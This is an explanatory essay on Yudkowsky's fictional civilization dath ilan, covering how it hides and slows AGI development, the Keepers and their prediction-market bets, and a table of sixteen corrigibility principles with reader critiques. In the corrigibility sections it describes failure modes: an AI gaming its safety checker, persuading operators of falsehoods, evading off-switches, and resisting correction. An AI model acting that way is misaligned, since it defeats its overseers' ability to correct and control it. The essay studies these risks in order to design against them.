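# How Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional civilization dath ilan handles the risk of artificial general intelligence

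## What dath ilan is and where its AGI policy is described

Dath ilan is a fictional alternate Earth that Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about since 2014. Yudkowsky writes about decision theory and artificial intelligence, and founded the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* on Kris Yotam's wiki credits him with popularising the idea of "friendly" AI. His work on a runaway "intelligence explosion" influenced the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

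In the fiction, dath ilan's leaders learn that artificial general intelligence could destroy their world. They slow progress in computing, keep the subject from the public and move a large share of their best minds into a secret project. Yudkowsky describes this policy piecemeal in a joke blog post, a question-and-answer session and several works of collaborative fiction, one of them very long. Most of the characters who discuss it belong to the public from whom the leaders hide the subject, so it matters which text a claim about dath ilan comes from and who is speaking.

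### The ideas behind the policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, or more. Alignment means making such a system's goals and behaviour fit what its makers intend and what is good for people. Two ideas that Yudkowsky mentions in the question-and-answer session help explain why he thinks alignment is hard. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim, including one that leaves no place for humans. Goodhart's curse is that when a system uses an imperfect measure of what people want, the harder it searches for options that score well, the more its search favours options where the measure is wrong. If both ideas hold, a powerful AGI with slightly wrong goals endangers everybody, and its makers may not get a second try.

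An information hazard is true knowledge that does harm when it spreads. AGI is a difficult case because some people who hear that it is possible and valuable will try to build it, but if nobody hears, nobody will work on making it safe. In dath ilan, citizens can bring such knowledge to an order of people called the Keepers. *Dath Ilan*, a wiki page by Yudkowsky and Ravid on the rationality forum LessWrong, gives the example of the dath ilani counterpart of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. She took her idea for nuclear weapons to the Keepers before eventually telling the government.

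A prediction market is a market in bets on future events. A typical contract pays one unit of money if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.97 means that traders collectively put the probability at about 97 percent. Dath ilani freeze almost all their dead in the hope of reviving them (about a hundred people a year are lost for good), and the price in one of their best-known markets implies a 97 percent chance that the frozen will be revived. A market can also price a policy before anyone adopts it. Traders bet on how people will later judge the policy if it is adopted, and usually get their stakes back if it isn't.

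### A world where Yudkowsky is average

Dath ilan is a fictional world whose median inhabitant is someone like Yudkowsky. It began as a joke at his own expense, in which he confessed that none of his ideas were original because he was an ordinary person from a place where schools taught them to everyone. Later texts developed the joke into a more detailed setting. According to Yudkowsky and Ravid, the average dath ilani would score 143 on an Earth IQ test. On the usual scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that is nearly three standard deviations above average, a level about one person in 500 reaches on Earth. If dath ilani scores vary as much as Earth's, about one in 500 dath ilani would score 186 or higher.

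For generations, dath ilan's government has practiced "heritage optimization", paying selected people, the clever and the altruistic, to have more children. It forbids nobody to have children. The world has one billion inhabitants and a single society, Civilization, with a single government, Governance. Its technology is no better than Earth's and perhaps slightly worse, but it is far better at getting large numbers of people to act together. Every child learns to reason about evidence and incentives. Dath ilani use the plain term "decision theory" for what specialists on Earth call functional decision theory, Yudkowsky's own account of rational choice.

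Dath ilan's AGI policy requires a great many people to put up with halts and silences that nobody explains to them. Its people are trained from childhood to ask what rule everyone would want everyone to follow, which makes them about as favourable to such a policy as any population one could invent. Some readers find the premise too convenient for that reason.

### The texts in order

Yudkowsky published "My April Fools Day Confession" on his Tumblr blog in 2014. The narrator is a dath ilani who found himself in Yudkowsky's body, with Yudkowsky's memories, and guessed that if his arrival had any purpose, it was to deal with Earth's coming intelligence explosion. Near the end, he says that dath ilan's silence about AI struck him only in retrospect.

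On 1 April 2021 Yudkowsky took questions on Facebook, again in character. With his approval, Ben Pace collected the exchange on LessWrong as "I'm from a parallel Earth with much higher coordination: AMA" ("ask me anything"), leaving out repetitive or unproductive threads. Much of it is about economics and social customs, but AGI comes up when Emielle Potgieter asks what the parallel Earth's biggest problem is. Yudkowsky and Ravid note that this second April Fools' text changed some of the backstory, so the later text is the better guide where the two differ.

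The stories are glowfic, a form of fiction that two or more people write in turns as a thread of forum posts. Each author writes for certain characters. A single post, or tag, can be one line or several pages, and most tags are written from one character's point of view. Yudkowsky writes under the name Iarwain.

Two of the threads follow Thellim, a dath ilani matchmaker. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilani sandboxes* credits both to Alicorn and Iarwain. "a dath ilani matchmaker in King Randale's court" puts her in the fantasy world of Velgarth, and "but hurting people is wrong" puts her in another setting, Eclipse. In nearly all dath ilan fiction, someone from a well-run world lands in a badly run one and keeps comparing the two. The same happens to a third character, the emergency medic Merrin, in a thread that Yudkowsky wrote with Swimmer963.

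*Project Lawful*, also known as *planecrash*, is by far the longest of these works, at more than a million words. Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* page lists Iarwain and lintamande as the story's authors. Its hero, a young dath ilani called Keltham, is in a plane crash and wakes in Golarion, a world of magic and active gods borrowed from the role-playing game Pathfinder. He finds himself among subjects of Cheliax, a state that serves Hell. According to TV Tropes' *Project Lawful* page, a Chelish woman named Carissa becomes central to a conspiracy to extract everything he knows for Cheliax's conquest of the world, while hiding from him that Cheliax and Hell hurt people. Keltham therefore spends much of the story teaching. Most of the book's information about dath ilan comes from his lessons, or from his thoughts as he tries to work out how Golarion differs from home.

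The book spans several threads. The first, "mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus", is long enough that fans have made a table of contents for it. That table, on Glowfic Wiki, divides the opening into "books" of 25,000 to 34,000 words each, and the third ends with a chapter called "Keepers". By a later thread, "the meeting of their minds", magic has made Keltham and Carissa far more intelligent, and they read each other's thoughts in alternating posts. Carissa grants that dath ilan suits the people who live there, but she shares few of its values, and she distrusts its mental techniques because it designed them to turn children into dath ilani. Keltham replies that dath ilan goes to great lengths to let children discover things, and themselves, on their own. Lintamande writes Carissa and Yudkowsky writes Keltham, so the criticism comes from a second author, but the book's facts about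 dath ilan are Yudkowsky's.

### The institutions

Governance has nine Legislators at the top and 324 Representatives below them. The highest Keeper first told the Legislators in secret about the danger of AGI. She and the Legislators then put a plan to the Representatives in an emergency closed assembly. The general public had no vote on the plan and did not know there was a decision to make.

The Keepers train in reasoning to a much higher standard than other citizens, and they hold the knowledge that Civilization judges too dangerous to share. Yudkowsky and Ravid also describe them as a counterweight to Governance. This makes their role in the AGI story odd, because they propose the policy and Governance adopts it. Ordinary dath ilani also have a check on the government, at least in spirit, in an annual holiday called the Oops It's Time To Overthrow the Government Festival.

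The Keepers influence daily life through the public prediction markets. When a proposal comes up, traders bet on whether people will later vote that it was a bad idea, and the Keepers occasionally bet against the proposal without giving a reason. Keltham has seen them do this in markets he follows, and he says most of what they bet against never happens. This works because citizens know that the Keepers have information they lack and believe that the Keepers use it honestly, so a bet can stop a project without anyone publishing the argument against it. The system is very useful to a government with a secret to protect, but it is hard to audit, and Keltham sees that corrupt Keepers could use the same bets to steer Civilization where they liked.

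### How far to trust each text

The main passages on AGI differ a good deal in who is speaking.

| Passage | Where it appears | Whose voice |
|---|---|---|
| The highest Keeper's emergency assembly | A glowfic thread, probably one of Thellim's | The narrator |
| Principles for building a limited AI in an emergency | "mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus" | The narrator |
| Public silence about existential risk | The 2014 confession | An ordinary citizen, guessing |
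| AGI as the likely biggest problem | The 2021 question-and-answer session | An ordinary citizen, guessing |
| The Keepers' unexplained bids | *Project Lawful* | Keltham, from experience |
| A possible purpose for the Great Screen | *Project Lawful* | Keltham, guessing |
| The 97 percent chance of reviving the frozen | *Project Lawful* | Keltham, quoting a market |

The assembly scene deserves the most weight because the narrator relates it directly. It takes place a few generations before Thellim's time, and none of the later viewpoint characters is present. It is less clear which thread the scene comes from. The reference to Thellim points to one of her two stories, but *How can I efficiently read all the dath ilan worldbuilding*, a question on LessWrong, recalls a long passage on the discovery of the AI problem "somewhere in planecrash". The narrator establishes that the highest Keeper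 made her speech, but in its opening she asks for controls on "multiple major technologies" without singling out AI. Readers take AGI to be the main danger because other passages fit that reading so well.

The most important of those is a list of principles for making a limited AI safely. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* places the list in "mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus", and a LessWrong post, *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, reproduces it. The text is again impersonal. It describes what Civilization has and has not thought wise to build, and it names the Basement of the World, the secret project, as the body that would apply the principles.

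The "Yudkowsky" of the two April Fools' texts knows much less. He is an average citizen whom nobody ever told the secret, so he reasons from what was missing in dath ilan. In the confession he writes "I strongly hypothesize" when he attributes the silence to a decision by dath ilan's serious people, and his answer to Potgieter begins "I'd assume". The narrated scene later confirmed his main guesses, that there was a danger and that the authorities hid it. He may still have been wrong about particulars, such as why a given subject got so much or so little public attention. The setting also changed over time. The 2014 text does not include the Great Screen, dath ilan's removal of its own history from public view.

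Keltham is a similar witness, and the glowfic form makes him easier to misread because Yudkowsky often writes his thoughts in the third person. At one point Keltham wonders whether dath ilan once had gods and whether the Great Screen exists to keep people from praying to them. The sentence reads like narration, but it is a guess by a young man who has just encountered a world full of gods. His reports of his own experience, such as what his schools taught, how a market behaved and which topics never came up, are better evidence, though he had only a young person's education. In *the meeting of their minds* he reflects that his teachers had taught him little of dath ilan's mental Art directly, since he was too young to need it and not clever enough to use it.

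Keltham quotes a market price of 97 percent for reviving the frozen dead. Some readers reasoned that revival would require an aligned AGI, and concluded that dath ilan has at least a 97 percent chance of solving alignment. Others pointed out that Civilization might revive its dead by some other route and never build an AGI. Yudkowsky has since agreed with the first group in a private message, which is good evidence of what he meant when he wrote the passage, but the text itself gives a figure only for revival.

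Some fan fiction about dath ilan is close enough to the original to be confused with it. Brennan's *dark ilan* follows Vellam, a cheese inspector who worked out the idea of AGI for himself, waited two years to report it, and then went to live in the laboratory at the Basement of the World. The story is a plausible account of what would happen to such a person, but Brennan labels it fan fiction, so it isn't evidence about Yudkowsky's world. A thread about Merrin's work in a dath ilani hospital, which Swimmer963 wrote without Yudkowsky, is closer to canon. Glowfic Wiki tags its version of the setting "dubiously canonical".

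## How the danger is hidden and computing is slowed

### The emergency assembly

The emergency assembly took place a few generations before Thellim's time. The highest Keeper had already met the Nine Legislators in secret, and they stood beside her as she spoke to the 324 Representatives.

She told the Representatives that the universe had turned out harsher and more dangerous than people had hoped, and that Civilization would have to put much of its effort into survival rather than improving people's lives. She wanted controls, slowdowns and halts on several major technologies, enforced by far more electronic surveillance than anyone had ever considered allowing. She also wanted roughly a fifth of the world's smart people, including those not yet born, to work on a secret project under maximum security while appearing to the public to have burned out or retired.

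She didn't tell the Representatives why. In principle she could have, but Civilization had not yet set up any way to stop the information from spreading, so telling 324 more people then would have added a noticeable risk. The Representatives had to approve the containment before anyone could safely tell them what it was for.

Dath ilan has a billion inhabitants, so each of the 324 represented about three million people. In *Project Lawful*, set generations later, there are roughly a thousand Representatives with 300,000 to three million votes each, according to a passage quoted in *Review: Planecrash*, an essay on the book. Civilization may have enlarged the body in between, or Yudkowsky may have changed his mind.

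After the speech, the highest Keeper killed herself in a way that destroyed her brain. Dath ilani call this true suicide, because nobody can freeze and later revive a destroyed brain. In a society where almost everyone expects to be revived, she gave up far more than the rest of an ordinary lifetime. Her death made the Representatives take her proposal more seriously, and they adopted it.

The narrator explains that this shouldn't have happened under dath ilan's own rules. If a leader could win an argument by destroying herself, only people willing to do so would become leaders. The sensible response is therefore to ignore the act, and a sensible person would foresee that and not try it. One reader complained that the Representatives, of all people, break a rule that every dath ilani child learns.

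Another reader answers that the rule makes the act more informative. A sane person who expects everyone to ignore a true suicide has no ordinary reason to attempt one, so either the highest Keeper had lost her mind or something was wrong on a scale the rule was never meant for. Dath ilani trust the sanity of Keepers more than almost anything else. As an invented example, suppose a Representative had previously given a one-in-a-hundred chance to a danger that extreme and a one-in-ten-thousand chance to the highest Keeper going mad. If those are the only explanations, and each is equally likely to lead to the act, the odds afterwards are a hundred to one in favour of the danger. If a politician with a one-in-ten chance of a breakdown did the same thing, the odds would be ten to one in favour of a breakdown.

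This makes sense of the Representatives' conclusion, but the bad incentive remains, because the next Keeper with a desperate case will know that true suicide can work. The narrator leaves room for an exception by saying that assenting would create the wrong incentives "in the world that was most probably the case". The Representatives may have decided that they were in a less probable one. The suicide was also much better evidence that she was sincere than that she was right, since a Keeper who was honestly mistaken about the danger might have done the same.

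### What an ordinary citizen can notice

Dath ilan's most drastic concealment is the Great Screen. Yudkowsky and Ravid describe it as an attempt to cut the world's entire history off from its present by hiding all the old books and mothballing all the old cities. Yudkowsky's announcement of *Project Lawful*, *ProjectLawful.com* (2022), adds that very few people now know what life was like before science, and attributes the decision to "mysterious reasons". The link to AGI is an inference from hints. Yudkowsky and Ravid also give a storytelling reason for the Screen, which is that a dath ilani who lands in a badly run world has little idea what such a society looks like and must learn from experience.

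Keltham knows that the Screen exists and that it took an enormous effort, but not what it protects. Along with his guess about gods, he realises that he knows no standard speculations about "hypothetical superagents", beings far more capable than people, although plenty of dath ilani could have thought of them and the idea leads to interesting questions. In a curious civilization, such a gap suggests that somebody created it deliberately. But the hidden superagents could be gods or aliens as easily as machines, and Keltham has just met gods.

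The slowdown in computing is harder to see from inside dath ilan. The narrator of the 2014 confession recalls that dath ilan's computing technology stalled about ten years before he came to Earth. Yudkowsky and Ravid call that version of the setting "later-retconned", meaning that Yudkowsky later rewrote it, but the 2021 answers also describe slow computing progress. The speaker in both texts can compare dath ilan with Earth, and the confession's narrator says that now that he lives here, he feels reasonably certain dath ilan could have built faster chips. Someone who had never left would have known only that computers had stopped improving, which might mean that engineers had reached a physical limit.

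Dath ilani also have one less reason to ask why chips aren't getting faster, because they already have self-driving cars. A retelling of the setting for Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering, explains how they built these cars with computers less advanced than Earth's. The cars run in closed tunnels with only automatic traffic, so the software doesn't have to cope with pedestrians, human drivers or deer. Earth could have solved this much easier problem by the early 2000s. Tunnels need electric cars, because petrol engines would fill them with fumes. Electric cars in turn need automatic driving, so that people can share a fleet and summon a car with an expensive long-range battery only for long trips. Because each part depended on the others, dath ilan agreed to build them all together, first in a test city.

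The confession's narrator says that nobody in dath ilan talked about nanotechnology, superviruses or advanced machine intelligence. But the theory behind AI safety was everywhere, and the question of how an agent able to modify itself should reason got a surprising amount of publicity. He guesses that the authorities wanted as many people as possible to check the basic theory their AI developers were using. In the 2021 answers, general education also covers the orthogonality thesis and Goodhart's curse, under the pretext of discussing hypothetical aliens and economic dysfunction. He could make "a ton of correct inferences" about AGI as soon as someone mentioned it. That would help if Civilization ever had to brief many people quickly, but it also means that one careless remark could give a citizen most of the secret.

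The Keepers' market bets bear most directly on the secret. Keltham remembers a proposal to push harder on teaching average children "computer-science" once the next generation was slightly smarter. The Keepers bet that people would later vote it a bad idea, and he still doesn't know why. He finds it credible that the subject damages how some people think, and that the Keepers would rather not point out how. This theory is reasonable but, as far as anyone can tell, wrong. He can tell from the bet which subject worries the Keepers, but he learned from his education a respectable explanation that has nothing to do with machines.

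### Why people heed the bets, and what would stop corrupt Keepers

Suppose the market puts the chance that people will regret a proposal at 10 percent, and the Keepers buy until the price implies 60 percent. A trader who still believes the chance is 10 percent could profit by betting against them only if the Keepers are wrong, and everyone knows the Keepers have information other people lack. So the trader stays out, the price stays high, and the proposal's supporters usually give up. One reader objected that the price in another market where Keepers trade is really "a press statement from the keepers", which seems a fair description of the price for blocked proposals too. Blocking a proposal also leaves the Keepers' judgement mostly untested, because traders get their stakes back and nobody finds out whether the proposal would have gone badly, so trust in these bets has to come from the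 Keepers' conduct elsewhere.

Keltham's account makes the bets sound like very persuasive advice, which citizens could presumably stop following. Dath ilan also has some general defences against bad rulers, which *Project Lawful* describes in detail and *Review: Planecrash* collects. Dath ilani try to give each power to one identifiable person, log every use of it and have somebody review the log. A voter can withdraw support from a Delegate, the lowest tier of politician, at any time, though adding a replacement to the voter's list takes 60 days. Delegates choose Electors, who choose Representatives, and the same rule applies at each level, so a loss of confidence among voters can quickly affect the higher tiers.

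If voting fails, people can revolt. Counting the rehearsal festivals, Civilization spends more on making sure its people could outfight a corrupted military than it spends on the military itself. Keltham says that under a tyranny everyone would wait for an obvious moment, such as a solar eclipse or the end of the year, and rise up together. Since nobody has to send a message to arrange this, even pervasive surveillance might not prevent it. *David Udell's Shortform* quotes a thought experiment from the book in which a dath ilani city wakes up one day with everyone knowing that it has a pharaoh entitled to order women off the street. Dath ilani grow up asking why they should obey, and the pharaoh would rule only as long as they saw a reason to.

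Most of these defences guard against Governance, and some rely on the Keepers to do so. For example, the head of the military reports to an oathsworn Keeper as well as to the Chief Executive, and the Keeper can block the commander's dismissal or a pay cut. If the Legislators ordered the army to crush all resistance, the commander could refuse and keep the job. This arrangement protects against corrupt politicians but not against a corrupt Keeper.

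The AGI policy is a hard case for dath ilan's system of checks on power. The highest Keeper and the Nine acted together, so neither checked the other. The Representatives could have refused, but they had to decide without the evidence. The public rehearses an uprising every year but doesn't know there is a decision to object to. Dath ilan's maxim about making power visible and reviewing its use can apply only among the few people who know the secret, and the texts don't show who reviews what those people do.

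### Could the secret hold?

One reader of the 2021 session couldn't see how a culture that stays healthy through transparency could also contain a completely secret conspiracy against technological progress. The number of people involved strengthens the objection. No text defines "smart", but if it means the top one percent of a billion people, a fifth of them is two million. Each of them has relatives and former colleagues who were trained from childhood to notice when an explanation doesn't fit.

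In reply, another reader pointed out that the average person on Earth has never heard of many ideas that could transform the world. The reader's example was iterated embryo selection, a proposal to breed several generations of embryos in the laboratory and pick the most promising each time. Nobody suppresses the idea, yet people discuss it only in obscure places. If intellectuals also agreed that a subject was dangerous to discuss, even those discussions might stop. The same reader had found the secrecy the least realistic part of dath ilan until thinking this through.

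The cover story has to explain why two million people are missing from their jobs, since the comparison with Earth explains only how an idea can stay obscure. Burnout and retirement are common, private and spread over whole careers, and people seldom investigate a friend's decision to stop working.

The secret could also survive many discoveries if the discoverers keep quiet or go to the Keepers. In Brennan's fan fiction *dark ilan*, one in ten of the people at the Basement of the World worked out the AGI conspiracy alone. The Keepers in that story treat AGI as a fairly mild information hazard, useful for secretly testing how people behave after discovering one. Yudkowsky's texts don't confirm any of this, but it is a more plausible way to keep a secret from clever people than hoping none of them will notice.

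A second objection is that the company with the fastest computers should drive its rivals out of business. Chip progress would then stop only if every company agreed to stop, and an agreement that wide is hard to hide. The Great Screen would help here, because people who have never seen a record of how fast computers once improved wouldn't know that progress had slowed. The highest Keeper also asked for limits on several technologies at once, so a citizen who noticed the limits on chips would have no special reason to single chips out. The plan is weakest with chip engineers, who would know what the next design could do. Somebody would have to recruit them, persuade them or forbid them to build it, and Yudkowsky doesn't say which.

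Another worry about the Keepers' bets is that using secret information to bet well gives some of it away. If a Keeper bet as if ignorant of the secret, the price would no longer serve as a warning. Betting the wrong way to hide the secret would be worse, because traders would follow and the dangerous project would go ahead. One reader answered that the warning matters more than the leak in this case, because the secret exists to keep computing from advancing too fast, and if it does advance too fast, "the Keepers have lost".

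A single bet reveals little, as Keltham's wrong guess about computer science shows, but anyone with a long list of bets could learn much more by looking for what the blocked proposals had in common. Keltham remarks that compiling a public list "wouldn't be an especially helpful act". The scheme seems to depend on a great many people showing the same discretion.

### Why hide all of history?

If the Great Screen exists to hide AGI, it covers far more history than necessary. The speed at which computers improved is revealing, but it is recent history, and the order in which people discovered fire and farming is unrelated. Brennan builds *dark ilan* around this problem. Vellam, already living at the Basement, tells a Keeper that hiding the century or two before the first computer would have been enough. He adds that Civilization leaves much bigger clues visible, including self-driving cars,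 computer vision and programs that trade in prediction markets.

The Keeper first replies that Civilization can't risk somebody starting an independent project on existential risks. She then says that the main hazard is the speed of progress, since ordinary dath ilani believe that computers improve slowly or not at all. Vellam points out that this justifies hiding only the recent past. When she brings up engineered pandemics and nanotechnology, he asks whether such pandemics arrived with writing. Keepers in the story swear never to lie, though they may mislead. Vellam notices that she has questioned his assumptions and his evidence without telling him he is wrong.

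He is right. The universe is full of superintelligences indifferent to humans, and throughout history people used rites to attract their attention and bargain for power or knowledge. The Keepers hid all of history because they could think of no other way to hide the evidence. Brennan treats this as comedy (cats turn out to be sapient, and Vellam ends up studying magic), but the comedy depends on a serious concession that hiding AGI alone doesn't justify the Screen. The explanation is also close to Keltham's guess about gods, but it conflicts with some other dath ilan fiction. In Brennan's story, Civilization has ceded the Moon and Mars to aliens and nobody goes there, whereas in the glowfic *aviation is the most dangerous routine activity* people travel to the Moon and "Planet Four", though rarely.

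A less exotic reason to hide all of history is that a smaller gap would have been a clue. If Civilization had removed only the last two centuries, a curious citizen could have asked what was invented then. Removing the whole past avoids singling out any period. That would explain the Screen's size, though taking all of history from a billion people is an extraordinary sacrifice to protect one fact about computers. Even so, the removal may be incomplete. If dath ilani were already freezing their dead when the Screen went up, some of the frozen remember the world before it, and Civilization has promised to wake them.

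## What the secret project does

Udell (2022), in *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility*, reproduces the main passage about the Basement of the World from *Project Lawful*. Somebody blurs the site out of satellite images, using better image-editing software than is supposed to exist. Its researchers are trying to build what the narrator calls a god, an AI that could safely take charge of a million galaxies. Civilization would assign more than a fifth of its brightest people to the project if it thought progress would grow faster than the risk.

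### Why the Basement waits

The builders expect the AI to examine and correct itself, so its first version can have flaws as long as that process still ends with the right goals. But the process can end at any of several "fixpoints", the narrator's term for sets of goals that an AI would keep on reflection once it had them. If the builders forgot to give any weight to people's freedom to change their minds, for example, the AI would reject proposals to add it, because it would judge them by goals that leave that freedom out.

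By the narrator's account, the researchers work to avoid losing one percent of the future's potential value, rather than to avoid complete disaster. Thomas Kwa, a reader, asked whether this meant a future 99 percent as good as possible or a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Udell took it to mean the first, a fear of permanently locking in slightly wrong values. This is an odd main worry for anyone who expects a badly made AGI to kill everybody, and it suggests that the Basement considers outright disaster the easier problem.

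Dath ilan plans to raise one more generation of researchers before making a real attempt, because each generation is cleverer than the last and the ethics of the cleverest people haven't yet begun to deteriorate. It loses little by waiting, since life is pleasant and anyone who would rather not live through the wait can be frozen. The plan depends on having enough time. The researchers have searched the sky for asteroids and dark comets and found none heading for the planet, and the secrecy and slow chips make it unlikely that anyone else will build an AGI first.

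Meanwhile they work on theory, and the narrator of the 2014 confession guessed that the public was unknowingly helping to check it. Thomas Kwa's *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* quotes the passage, which mentions "reflective consistency". A way of making decisions is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it and can rewrite itself would choose to keep it. This is close to the Basement's question about fixpoints, but people can study it as pure theory without thinking about machines. The narrator says he learned timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, in this way. He remembers less clearly the work on "tiling" agents, which concerns how an agent can trust a successor that it builds.

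Open checking of this kind would catch a mistake in a proof, but not the Basement's use of a sound proof on the wrong machine, because nobody outside the Basement knows there is a machine.

### The emergency design

If a comet threatened the planet, the Basement would build a limited AI to solve that one problem. It hasn't built one in reserve. The dath ilani have a saying that people who build a bomb can't be surprised when it goes off, whatever safeguards they added. But the researchers have worked out the theory in advance so that they could build such a system quickly.

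The theory is about corrigibility, which means that an AI lets its makers correct it, change it or shut it down without resisting. Corrigibility matters most when the makers have made some other mistake, because an AI with slightly wrong goals would normally have reason to stop anyone from correcting those goals. The narrator lists sixteen principles of corrigibility.

| Principle | What the builders aim for | What could otherwise go wrong |
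|---|---|---|
| Unpersonhood | No conscious experience | They create a person in order to use it |
| Taskishness | A task with limits on time, space, knowledge and effort | The AI never considers the job finished |
| Mild optimization | Adequate solutions, never the best | The top-scoring solution is extreme in other ways |
| Bounded utilities and probabilities | Stakes from 0 to 1, and a floor on probabilities | Remote but enormous possibilities take over its decisions |
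| Low impact | Few effects beyond those the task entails | It does the job and wrecks something else |
| Myopia | Separate copies for short stages of the work | It makes long-range plans |
| Separate superior questioners | Independent yes-or-no safety checks | The planner finds ways to satisfy its own checks |
| Conservatism | Ordinary means before exotic ones | Unfamiliar methods have unfamiliar effects |
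| Conceptual legibility | Reasoning in concepts the operators share | Nobody else understands the plan |
| Operator-looping | People do key steps where they can | The AI takes dangerous steps alone |
| Whitelisting | A list of what to allow | A list of what to forbid misses something |
| Shutdownability | Off-switches in the AI and in all its plans | Its machines keep running without it |
| Behaviorism | No models of other minds | An imagined mind manipulates it |
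| Design-space anti-optimization separation | No copy of people's true values inside | A small fault makes it pursue the opposite |
| Domaining | Only the knowledge the task needs | It combines fields into a dangerous plan |
| Hard problem of corrigibility | A general grasp of corrigibility | The rest of the list has gaps |

The first principle, that the AI must not be conscious, is a moral one. A conscious AI could be just as safe, but the other principles all involve confining the AI, and it would be wrong to confine a conscious one to a single job. One reader objected that experience may come automatically with intelligence, which would make the rule impossible to follow, and that if it doesn't, evolution has probably left some humans without experience. Another reader replied that experience may depend on something specific, such as a system modelling itself modelling itself, which designers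 can control more carefully than evolution did. The Basement is supposed to know the answer. Its experts would say that anyone who understood minds too poorly to leave out consciousness would die trying to build an AI anyway.

The narrator illustrates bounded tasks with an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, with no penalty for extra effort. Raising the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 percent adds 0.0009 to its expected score, so the broom fetches another bucket in case it misjudged the level. It keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. The builders should have told it how long the cauldron had to stay full, and that 99.9 percent was good enough. The AI's builders apply similar limits to each step of its thinking. It considers ten examples of a category rather than all of them, and it looks for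 a strategy until it finds one or five minutes have passed.

The limits on stakes and probabilities work together. If the best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0, an event with a probability of one in a million can change the expected score by at most a millionth. An AI that still plans around such an event has probably malfunctioned, so it should stop and raise an error.

Low impact is harder to define. The builders want the AI to avoid side effects except those that come with nearly any ordinary way of doing the job. Averaged over many ways of filling a cauldron, some water leaves the well and none covers the floor, so only the flood counts as impact. The narrator admits this is much easier to put into words than into mathematics, because the AI learns its own picture of the world and the builders can't know in advance what concepts it will contain. Telling the AI to have as little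 impact as possible would be a disaster too. The AI might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died, since a survivor would go on affecting the world.

Short horizons keep any one part of the AI from planning far ahead. To deflect a comet, for example, one copy might design an engine to a fixed specification and another might plan the flight, and neither would look beyond its own stage. But a design that looks fine today may still do harm next year, so the builders add a separate checker that can look further ahead and answers only yes or no. They don't let the planner use those answers to improve its plans, because it would then search for plans that pass the check and would tend to find ones the checker wrongly approves, a problem called Goodhart's curse.

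Readable concepts let the operators inspect the AI's reasoning directly. Without them, the operators would have to rely on the AI to explain a plan that no human could follow. The AI would choose words that put people in a state called "understanding", and an AI that is good at this is also good at persuading them of falsehoods.

Building an AI that accepts its off-switch, and doesn't try to get anyone to press it, is "no challenge at all" for dath ilan. The Basement now has a broader requirement that everything the AI designs must also have an off-switch, because an AI with an off-switch could still have built other machines without one. After somebody presses one of these switches, the plan it belongs to should have little further effect.

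### Why the design is only a stopgap

The Basement calls one of the main ideas behind its real project "unity of will". An AI that wants what its makers want needs no restraints. If the makers add restraints, they expect a conflict, and they should ask why they are building something that would otherwise hurt them. Limiting how hard the AI searches helps only if the harmful options come late in the search, and one might turn up early. By this standard the emergency design is bad, and a careful civilization would use it only if it was about to lose everything.

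The Basement wouldn't give the emergency AI a copy of human values, even a perfect one. A system containing an exact description of what people value would also contain a description of what they would hate most. One flipped sign in its goals would make it produce what they hate, and a hostile superintelligence could threaten to produce the same thing as a form of blackmail. A system whose only goal concerns a comet would not contain that description.

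Keltham reaches a similar conclusion from Golarion's own gods. Pharasma, who judges the dead, counts any soul trading as Evil and sends people to Hell for it. Asmodeus, the god who rules Hell, exploits the rule to collect people who meant no harm. Keltham guesses that some earlier civilization tried to build an entity of intermediate power and gave it a distorted copy of human ideas about punishment. Soul trading may have been a good sign of wickedness in that world until somebody gained from making people look wicked. He wishes Pharasma were entirely inhuman, because then she would have used her resources to make odd shapes and not cared about hurting people. This guess about Pharasma explains why he would give any god he built a narrow problem and keep his own values out of it.

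The sixteenth principle is that the AI should understand corrigibility in general. Such an AI would fill the gaps in the list by itself, and might invent off-switches for its plans even if the operators hadn't thought of them. Nobody in the Basement would put this into a rushed design, because it is much harder to specify than the other fifteen, and people who could be trusted to get it right should be building the real design instead.

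### The June 2022 challenge

Before publishing the list in June 2022, Yudkowsky invited LessWrong readers to write a better one within about a day. The top-rated comment on his recent post "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which listed reasons to expect disaster, had claimed that many other people could have written the post. He meant the invitation as a test of that claim, though he doubted that such tests persuade anyone. As far as he knew, he had invented every principle of this kind except myopia and Jessica Taylor's "quantilization", in which an AI picks at random from a top fraction of its options rather than taking the best. One reader pointed out that the people best able to answer were likely to be busy.

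Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, produced fifteen items in about forty minutes. Two of them, short horizons and settling for adequate solutions, were already familiar. Others were not on the Basement's list. Kulveit would make the AI want to stop existing, so that finishing the task became the easiest way to achieve that. He would penalise it for affecting distant parts of the world, and hide tripwires in the environment that carried a heavy penalty if it disturbed them. He also suggested leaving it unsure whether it was in a simulation. The Basement would reject this because an AI that wonders who is simulating it has to think about what they want, which behaviorism is meant to prevent.

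Kulveit also proposed a model of human approval to guide the AI and an independent system to translate its reasoning. Another respondent had left out advice against designs they considered obviously stupid, such as training any part of the system for human approval or handing interpretation to another AI. Both took the exercise seriously, but they disagreed about whether some ideas were safeguards or mistakes. Kwa first thought that most of the difference between Yudkowsky's list and the others was a matter of taste. After talking to Yudkowsky, he found the list "pretty good and non-arbitrary", though still with a large element of taste.

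Paul Christiano, who had done much of the early work on training AI from human feedback, had predicted that it would come down to taste. He also thought a list of principles was at the wrong level of abstraction. He wanted to know what features of a system, or of the way people produce it, make it corrigible, and he didn't see the use of a long list of aspects such as "shuts down when asked". His criticism is fair for shutdownability and low impact, which describe results, but weaker for myopia or separate questioners, which guide a designer in dividing up the work.

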